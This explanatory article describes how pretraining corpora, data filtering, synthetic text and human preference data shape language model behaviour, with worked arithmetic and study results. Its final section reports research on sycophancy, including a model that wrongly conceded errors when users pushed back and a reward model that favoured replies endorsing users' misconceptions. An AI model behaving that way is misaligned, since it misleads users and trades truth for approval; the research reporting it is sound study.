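# What training corpora encode, and how it shapes the behaviour of language models

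## How does text become a trained model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers gather a training corpus, which is a very large collection of human writing with some records of people's choices and conversations. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model until its predictions fit that collection. The model gets from this process what it can say about chemistry or French history without looking it up, as well as the opinions it leans towards and its manner of talking. How far the corpus determines what the model later does is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on details of the procedure.

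### Tokens, parameters and the loss

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. A token can be a character, a word or a piece of a word (*Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, 2020), and many modern models use pieces. The list of possible tokens is long but finite. The list for Apertus, an openly documented model family from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has 131,072 text tokens (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Common English words usually take one token and unusual surnames three or four.

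A model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers. The program combines them with the incoming tokens by multiplication and addition to produce one probability for each entry in the list. At the start of training the parameters are random, so the probabilities are useless. The model learns only through changes to these numbers. The finished model does not contain the corpus, so it would run exactly as before if a developer deleted the corpus.

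The changes come from next-token prediction. The program takes a passage from the corpus and has the model assign probabilities to whatever might follow. After "The food was", to borrow an example from Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, a model could put high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". The program then looks up the token that really comes next and records the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 (in natural logarithms), one of 0.1 costs 2.30, and one of 0.001 costs 6.91. The average of these costs over the text is the loss, or cross-entropy:

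loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The program moves every parameter slightly in that direction, then does the same with the next batch of text. The main training run for the smaller version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). It therefore took well over a million of these steps.

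### Facts and opinions as frequencies

Suppose that the words "the capital of X is" occur 1,000 times in a corpus. Y comes next 990 times, and Z comes next 10 times, thanks to old maps, slips of the pen and perhaps a novel. Suppose also that Y and Z are single tokens. If the model gives Y the probability q and gives Z the rest, its average loss over these 1,000 places is

L(q) = −0.99 log q − 0.01 log(1 − q)

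The slope of this curve is zero where 0.99/q = 0.01/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.99 and a loss of 0.056. A model with a lower q of 0.9 has a loss of 0.127. Raising q to 0.999 also gives a higher loss, 0.070, because the ten places where Z follows then add more to the loss. At q = 1, the loss would be infinite. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the proportions of the corpus, including its errors.

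Saunshi and colleagues state that, across all the contexts in a corpus, the loss has a single lowest point, where the model's probabilities equal the corpus's conditional probabilities. Training pushes a model towards this point, though they add that no real model reaches it, because the data are limited, the optimisation is imperfect and a model can express only so much.

Suppose the corpus continues "inheritance tax is" with "fair" 60 times in 100 and "unfair" 40 times. By the same algebra, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. That loss is 0.673, far higher than for the capital city, because people's views on the tax are harder to predict than what they write about the capital. A model that gave "fair" a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.85. The model learns both the fact and the opinion as conditional frequencies, and nothing in the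 calculation distinguishes between them.

The model's probabilities are conditional, meaning that they depend on everything earlier in the passage. A 60 to 40 split on inheritance tax across the whole corpus may be 90 to 10 on one forum and 20 to 80 on another, and a model that matches the split on each forum has the lowest loss. Such a model estimates what a given sort of writer would put next, rather than holding a single opinion on the tax.

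The model's output also depends on how a program chooses tokens from these probabilities. If the program draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, the model will call the tax fair about 60 times in 100. If it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, the model will call the tax fair every time. Greedy decoding helps with the capital city, where 99 right answers in 100 become 100, but it removes the minority opinion on the tax. A model can therefore look far more one-sided than its corpus even if nobody trained it to take a side.

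Real models seem to follow this arithmetic fairly closely before they are trained as assistants. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions many times and grouped answers with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"). They compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. For models with no assistant training that replied in a word or a sentence, the two matched well, so an answer with a 70 percent share was right about 70 percent of the time. Their explanation is that an overconfident model could lower its loss with a simple correction, which training would already have made. This evidence is indirect because the study compared answer shares with accuracy, not with counts in the corpus.

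As a first approximation, language models seem to reproduce competing claims in proportion to how often each appears in training, with a modest discount for mistakes that have no pattern. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave it 59 percent, while smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every size, a small shortfall that Krestnikov attributes to the length of the solutions. One false rule of a different construction did lose some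 probability to the correct solution. These results come from a single-author preprint about very small models doing mostly school mathematics.

### Why a table of counts will not do

If the loss is lowest at the corpus frequencies, why not simply count? Engineers did so for decades. An n-gram model divides the number of times a context occurs with a given next token by the number of times the context occurs at all:

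p(token | context) = count(context, token) / count(context)

Most contexts have a count of zero, so a table of counts can't be used to predict what follows them. With 131,072 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^51 possible sequences of ten. Most of those are gibberish, but the problem is nearly as bad for real prose. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) examined Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the cut-off date of the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens. It found that 98 percent of the ten-token sequences in that newer writing do not occur in the Pile.

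In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) pushed prediction by counting close to its limit. A plain table of five-token sequences for their corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, so they built an index instead. It finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts what follows it there. The index predicted the next token of human writing correctly 47 percent of the time, against 29 percent for five-token counts, and mixing its predictions into those of neural models improved them considerably. But the typical match covered only six tokens of context. The method was therefore good at finishing names and stock phrases but poor at recalling facts, which can depend on a word, such as the name of a country, three sentences earlier.

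The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 850 tokens for each of them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates its pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes, assuming 4 bytes per token. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 14 gigabytes, about 1,700 times less. A model can lower its loss across that much text only if the same parameters are useful in many contexts, so that what it learns from "the capital of X is" also helps with "X's capital city" and with sentences that never appeared in the text. This is called generalisation, which means correct or consistent behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. A model that generalises can still store some text verbatim. Merrill and colleagues found one model reproducing 64 tokens of a software licence that appears 45,000 times in the Pile.

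### From base model to assistant

Developers train language models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in general text, mostly web pages. After any midtraining, the result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

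Midtraining keeps the same loss but switches to a smaller, selected corpus. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, questions with answers and examples of instructions, and then trained on long documents. Some researchers also write documents specifically for midtraining, to give a model particular facts, rules or motives. The stage is loosely defined, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) points to a debate over whether it is distinct.

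Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually through some combination of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example conversations. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses in which a person or a model has judged one better, and makes the better response more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, and training makes those that score highly more probable. The scores come from a program that checks the answers or from a reward model trained on judgements by people or models.

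Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning break the link between a model's output and corpus frequencies, because reproducing the corpus no longer earns the best score. Nakkiran and colleagues measured one effect in models with assistant training, whose confidence no longer reliably matched their accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar findings. It mentions, as one cause, that reward models often score confident responses highly whether or not they are correct.

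Most companies do not publish their token counts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* collects token counts by training stage for Olmo 3 and another open model. The experimental model of Tice and colleagues shows the scale at which a research group can afford to train from scratch.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens, including long documents | Post-training tokens |
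|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| Open model with SmolTalk2 post-training data | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| Tice and colleagues (6.9 billion parameters) | 500 billion | 50 billion | about 4 billion (fine-tuning only) |

Apertus used even more data. Its first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and version 1.5 continued from there with roughly 4 trillion more for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion one, this time including images and audio. Most of the cost of training comes from the stage that processes the most tokens. Ettinger and colleagues attribute over 90 percent of all their computing to the base model. Training their 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took another nine.

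### What "encode" can mean

People often say that a model "encodes" a fact or a prejudice from its training text. They may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the corpus contains the statement. One can check this by searching the corpus if the developer has published it and somebody has built an index like those of Liu and colleagues or Merrill and colleagues. Finding the statement there does not yet show anything about the model.

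A stronger claim is that the parameters carry information about the statement. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests for this by giving a model the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact and checking whether the model completes the fact. Success is good evidence that the parameters encode the fact, though the model may also have inferred it from other facts or guessed well. A model that completes a fact in its original context may still fail to answer a direct question about it, so the paper distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports strong signs of "hidden knowledge", where a function of the model's internal state ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any method that uses only the model's outputs.

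The strongest claim is that the model's behaviour depends on the statement. The natural test is to change the text or the parameters and see whether the behaviour changes too. Tice and colleagues changed the text, which is the more expensive option, by training four versions of one model that differed only in the text about AI in their training corpora.

Information stored in a model's parameters does not always affect its behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. On later decisions where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples replaced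 by ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the second model could still state the charter's clauses and endorsed them about as often as the first, but it usually sent the cheapest crew.

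## What do written training corpora contain, and whose writing is it?

Most of the text in a training corpus comes from web pages that people wrote for their own purposes, such as selling a car or arguing about a film. A model's loss is lowest when it reproduces the proportions of its corpus, so developers affect what it learns when they choose which pages to keep and how often to repeat them. The Allen Institute for AI documented these choices for Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3.

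### From web crawl to clean text

Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, has copied publicly accessible web pages since 2008 and now completes a crawl about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 crawls from 2019 to 2026. The average crawl held 2.74 billion pages, of which 1.59 billion had at least 500 characters of main text. The crawler cannot reach pages behind a login, sites that block it or the contents of apps, so many big social media platforms are missing.

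Ettinger and colleagues took 104 web crawls, the last from December 2024, and stripped out the code to leave 252.6 billion text documents. They then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repetition. They kept only the pages that a small program identified as English. After these steps, 38.8 billion documents remained.

Deleting exact duplicates removed 67 percent of those documents and left 12.8 billion. The next step removed near-duplicates, such as one article on several sites under different headers, keeping only the most recent version and leaving 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across the corpus, leaving 9.7 billion documents. Researchers had already found heavy duplication in older corpora. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar and colleagues (2023) found that about half the documents in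 RedPajama, an open corpus, were duplicates.

Deduplication saves computation, but it also discards information. Ettinger and colleagues note that documents with many copies tend to be somewhat better than others. They deleted the copies anyway because they wanted to choose which documents to repeat.

### What a quality filter selects

Developers usually go on to score the remaining pages for "quality". *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the standard method. The developer chooses a reference set of good text and trains a small classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores every page in the corpus, and the developer keeps some top fraction. If the classifier sees equal amounts of both kinds of text, the ideal score for a page x is

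score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of drawing that page from the reference set and from the web. A page gets a high score by resembling the reference set, and the truth of its claims does not enter the formula.

The reference set for Olmo 3 consisted of answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. A page therefore counts as good if it reads like a chatbot's writing or a Reddit explanation. Olmo 3's predecessor used a similar classifier in a simpler way. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), that model's web text was the top 10 percent of an already cleaned corpus.

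Changing the reference set changes which text a filter keeps. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered for educational material, with DCLM, whose filter was trained on instruction data and the same Reddit forum. Models trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and academic knowledge. Models trained on the same amount of DCLM did better on two tests of common sense, which fits the text's more conversational style. The developers ended up using a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

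A classifier's score can also reflect a text's style rather than its substance. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise the score an educational classifier gives it. This could let poor pages into the corpus, and it presumably keeps out some good pages by people who write differently. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that such classifiers can remove good text in dialect and colloquial language.

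Researchers have found side effects of filtering since the early audits. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, an influential filtered version of Common Crawl. They found a heavy skew towards English and American content, with many patents and newspaper articles, as *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) recounts. The filters against pornography and hate speech had also removed legitimate pages about same-sex marriage. In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) used the self-descriptions on 10.3 million websites to find out who ran them, and then applied ten common filters. Some quality classifiers in effect selected by topic, and some language filters missed English from certain parts of the world.

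Filters have become more varied since then. *Data Caricatures* (2025), an audit of African American Language in training corpora, covers 16 of them, including some that use a large language model to grade each page. Those grades reflect the preferences of the grading model, which was itself trained on a filtered corpus.

The case for filtering is that models trained on filtered text score higher on benchmarks, which are the developers' own measure of success. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that the pages that pass the usual classifiers tend to resemble the benchmark datasets. Some of the gain may therefore come from selecting text that is similar to the benchmarks.

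### The final mix

Dolma 3 combines the web pages with several smaller sources, and the developers chose the proportions by experiment. They trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixes, measured each model's loss on benchmark answers, and fitted equations that predict the loss from the mix. They then picked the mix with the lowest predicted average loss. They had designed the benchmarks to prioritize science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the procedure gave much more weight to web pages on science and software. In a trial with larger models, the new weights lowered the loss on average but raised it on 13 of 54 tasks. When the developers used benchmarks that stressed other skills, the procedure produced different mixes.

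Within each topic, pages with higher quality scores could appear up to seven times. Ettinger and colleagues give an example curve that drops the bottom 40 percent of pages and repeats the top 5 percent so that each appears seven times. Only about a third of the 9.7 billion cleaned web documents reached the final mix.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Mix divided by available |
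|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

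This training mix included the average page of mathematics more than four times. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied four of every 10,000 tokens. The list has no separate collection of novels or other trade books.

These steps can change the balance of opinion in a corpus even if nobody intends it. Suppose that 60 web pages call inheritance tax fair and 40 call it unfair, but 31 of the 60 are copies of one news agency report. Deduplication leaves 30 against 40. If a quality filter then removes half of the 40 because they are low-scoring forum posts, the count becomes 30 to 20, which happens to restore the original proportions. If five of the 30 are polished explainers that the developers include seven times each, the final count is 60 to 20. A model with the lowest possible loss would then call the tax fair 75 percent of the time.

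*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that code and mathematics make up 15 percent of the first-stage data for SmolLM3, another open model, compared with about 10 percent for Olmo 3. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, which avoids most copyright disputes. Its web quality classifier has an extremely low threshold, meant to remove only noise.

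Far less is public about the leading closed models. In 2020, OpenAI published the sources and weights for GPT-3, including a web collection of 19 billion tokens that made up 22 percent of the training mix. OpenAI has given no such details for its newer models, as *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* points out. Visokay and colleagues state that the most widely used models train on filtered Common Crawl text, so the open corpora probably resemble the closed ones in part. Nobody outside the companies can check the filters, the proportions or the private sources.

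### Languages, places and authors

The typical author in a raw web crawl has a small website and often something to sell. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In August 2026, the lowest-ranked 99 percent held 70.5 percent of the pages with enough text to count. These sites are small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The top 0.001 percent, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, held 2.7 percent.

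Governments also write a good deal of the text in training corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched two large corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for the web addresses of state media and found 118 million articles from 136 countries. All these articles had passed the corpora's quality filters. The search left out countries with 10,000 pages or fewer.

English makes up a smaller share of the web than of most training corpora. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 35.9 percent of the pages in the August 2026 crawl were only in English, 37.3 percent had no English, and most of the rest mixed English with another language. A developer who keeps only English, as Dolma 3's developers did, discards over a third of the web.

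The amount of text varies widely among languages other than English. *FineWeb2* (2025), which excludes English, lists 589 billion words of Russian, 544 billion of Mandarin and 331 billion of Japanese. Italian has 139 billion and Indonesian 60 billion, although Indonesia has more than four times as many people as Italy. A page's language is not enough to tell where it comes from, since people in Lagos and Leeds both write in English. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) therefore used web addresses to assign pages to regions, and sorted them by cultural topic. It found some text for every combination of region and topic it examined, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100.

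Recent writing outweighs older writing because people put more text online each year. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) warns that this growth alone can make climate disasters seem to be increasing. It also notes that disasters that strike rural people, older people and those with little internet access may be under-represented on social media. Deduplication further increased the share of recent text in Dolma 3, because it kept the latest version of each near-duplicate. The corpus's web pages run to December 2024, but its Wikipedia text ends in March 2023.

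Few of the people whose writing is in training corpora agreed to its use. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, describe the corpus as the work of "a wild mix of authors", willing or unwilling. *FlexOlmo* (2025) reports that many sources have restricted access since its developers downloaded Common Crawl. Reddit changed its policy in 2023, and the Reddit collection used for earlier open models is no longer freely available. Old copies remain in existing corpora, so a model may have learned a lot from a site's older pages but little from anything posted after the site restricted access.

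### What people do not write down

Even a complete copy of the web would give a distorted picture of the world, because people write about what seems worth mentioning. This is called reporting bias, a term that *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) traces to work by Gordon and Van Durme in 2013. In the paper's example, people breathe constantly but rarely write about it, because readers already know.

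A little arithmetic shows how large the distortion can get. Suppose that 99 percent of sheep are white and 1 percent are black. Suppose also that people who write about a white sheep mention its colour once in 1,000 times, while people who write about a black one mention it once in ten. Among the sheep whose colour appears in the text, the share of black ones is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.50

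A model that matched the corpus perfectly would make half of these sheep black. More text of the same kind would not help, because the proportion would stay the same. A different kind of text could help, such as a children's book or an encyclopedia entry that states the usual colour. This may be one reason large corpora cause fewer absurd mistakes than the sheep example suggests.

*Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (2024) counts scientists' habit of publishing experiments that worked and leaving out those that failed as a form of reporting bias. Academic PDFs make up 13.6 percent of Dolma 3, so a model trained on it presumably learns from a far higher proportion of successful experiments than laboratories produce.

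Some knowledge is rarely written down. A recipe tells the cook to knead dough until it is elastic, but an experienced baker judges this by touch and would struggle to describe the feeling. Text about a skill mostly covers the parts that people can explain, and people who enjoy explaining write more of it than people who are only good at the skill.

### Text that models wrote

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of the web has come from language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, about 24 percent of pages with enough text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. The share was 32.8 percent for English-only pages and 17.0 percent for pages without English. It was 29.5 percent on .com sites, 6.1 percent on .edu and 5.8 percent on .gov. The overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, it would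 have been about 11 percent at the start of 2025, just after the last crawl in Dolma 3, and most of that corpus is older.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same open detector and found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English pages from July 2026, a much lower figure. Part of the gap comes from the detector's settings. On pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text, it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages for Visokay and colleagues, but only about 1 percent for Bestvater and colleagues. A stricter setting also misses more AI text. Visokay and colleagues corrected for both false flags and misses, whereas Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for misses.

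Their correction depends on accurate error rates for the detector. In tests on fully AI-generated text from 2023-era models, the detector caught about 72 percent of the English text but only 36 percent of the text in other languages, so the estimate for pages without English is weaker. Both studies also count pages, so a human article that a chatbot tidied up counts as much as one it wrote from scratch. Both describe the raw crawl, and a quality filter trained on chatbot conversations, like the one for Olmo 3, could well raise the proportion of chatbot prose.

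Whether this harms later models depends on how developers use the text. Suppose one sentence in a million in a corpus is about a minor saint, and a model has learned this proportion exactly. A developer has the model write a million sentences and trains a second model on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the saint is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If none does, the second model can't learn about the saint. Each further generation loses more rare subjects, while the common ones survive. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) named this process model collapse and demonstrated it in a series of small language models, each trained on text from the one before.

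On the real web, though, new text is added to the old text rather than replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases, first in a simple statistical model that can be solved exactly. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's error. If new data are added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.65 times the first generation's, the limit of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. Small language models behaved similarly. Outright collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep the human text, but variety could still decline gradually.

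Developers now add model-written text on purpose. In the midtraining mix for Olmo 3, sources labelled synthetic make up about 58 percent of the tokens. Many are rewritten human text. One model turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and another rewrote web pages on mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate sources by continuing training on 10 billion tokens, typically half from the new source and half from the web, and comparing the result with training on web text alone. One set of 5.6 billion tokens of rewritten mathematics raised a model's score on a test of school arithmetic problems by 27 points compared with before the extra training. But of five kinds of synthetic text from a single outside collection, they kept only the question-and-answer pairs. The other four, which included condensed web pages and lists of facts drawn from web pages, did worse than natural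 text.

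## What do records of people's choices and conversations add?

Web pages contain few judgements of a chatbot's replies, so developers collect them from hired raters and users and use them in post-training. These collections are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, but they strongly affect which of its possible replies a model gives most often.

### Votes, ratings and logs

The standard record is a paired comparison, in which a rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. In 2022 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a much-used collection of these, HH-RLHF. The crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website since renamed LMArena, visitors put their own questions to two models and vote for one of the answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) note in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*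 that these voters have real questions but come from a narrow community and often ask about coding.

In chat applications, users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These ratings don't compare one reply with another, and they come only from users who bother to click. Conversation logs usually contain no ratings, but they show what people ask, which depends on who is asking. In the conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected, older people brought up elections and travel more often than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

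Models also act as raters, mainly because human judgements are expensive. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward model for Claude 2 learned about helpfulness from human judgements and about harmlessness from a model's judgements.

### Who the raters are

Only 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, an average of about 1,470 each. To include a wider range of people, Kirk and colleagues paid 1,500 participants £9 an hour in late 2023 to talk with 21 models and score the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Some conversations could be about anything, while others were about the participants' values or something controversial in their country. The participants were born in 75 countries, and the British and American samples roughly matched the census. But they all spoke English and did paid tasks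 on the same online platform, and the group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, is larger and mostly not in English. Its raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four replies at a time (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country.

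| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

With one rater per prompt, nobody can tell whether a surprising choice reflects a common taste, an unusual one or a slip.

Raters can choose only among the replies they see, and models write most of those. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, showing them several replies to everyday requests. The replies ranged from traditional to secular values, or from valuing security to valuing self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their replies were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only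 41 percent of people's preference scores. When the researchers sampled sets of four replies from a model in the ordinary way, only 15 percent of the sets included a reply that leaned traditional. Asking a single model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

The researchers then trained models on both kinds of set. A model judge picked the reply in each set that best fitted one chosen value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets beat their original versions on that value about as often as chance would predict. Fine-tuning on the diverse sets raised the win rate to between 70 and 90 percent. The same judge also graded the results, which may inflate the win rates, but this applies to both kinds of set.

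### From choices to scores to behaviour

A reward model turns choices into numbers. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every reply has a score s and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, using the same logarithmic loss that pretraining applies to tokens. If 60 raters in 100 prefer A, the loss is lowest when A leads by log(60/40), or 0.41 points. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

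Reinforcement learning on these scores usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the distribution that this procedure approximates:

tuned probability of y = (1/Z) × base probability of y × exp(β × reward of y)

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how heavily the reward counts against the penalty.

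To adapt an example of theirs, suppose that someone asks a model for the greatest thing ever, in one word. The base model gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.8 and "Love" 0.2, and the reward model scores "Love" one point higher. With β at 1, "Love" has a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 against 0.8 for "Freedom", so its probability is 0.54/1.34, or 0.40. With β at 2, it is 0.65. "Love" overtakes "Freedom" only when β times its lead in reward score exceeds log(0.8/0.2), which is 1.39. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point lead means that 73 raters in 100 prefer "Love", yet at β = 1 the tuned model still produces "Freedom" more often because the base model did. Developers also build the reward model from a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it inherits some of that model's leanings.

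Preference data mostly changes how likely a model is to say things it could already say, because a reply with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The choices also contain too little information to do much else. A choice among four replies contains at most two bits, so all 233,319 choices in Community Alignment amount to less than 60 kilobytes, compared with terabytes of pretraining text.

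### What raters reward besides quality

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena voters strongly prefer clear, thorough, accurate and concise responses. It attributes this partly to the wide range of models on the site, many of them weak.

Other features also win votes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets for such features without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a small neural network on the differences between paired replies and had a language model describe the patterns the network found. They then estimated how much each pattern changed a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant because earlier research had found that raters in many datasets favour longer replies.

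On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. This may help make models with assistant training overconfident, and Movva and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. Raters' preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes these datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

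These figures are correlations, and they exclude questions with one correct answer, such as mathematics problems, where accuracy presumably matters more. Kirk and colleagues found similar influences in PRISM. Longer replies scored higher, even though the team had told the models to keep replies to 50 words. Refusals scored lower. But length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6 percent of the variation in scores.

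Movva and colleagues tested one pattern in Chatbot Arena votes, in which refusals lost to replies that were often unsafe, by changing the data. They reversed the votes in the 1,000 strongest cases and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. Its other scores did not noticeably change.

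### Agreement with the user

In this field, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested in 2023. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested whether preference data encourages models to agree with users. It used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of HH-RLHF replies on 23 features, then predicted the raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

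They also tested the reward model for Claude 2 on users' misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45 percent of the time. The researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts with the help of a reward model, so a typical sycophantic reply would probably have scored lower.

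Preference data can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but two kinds declined when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of several replies from another model.

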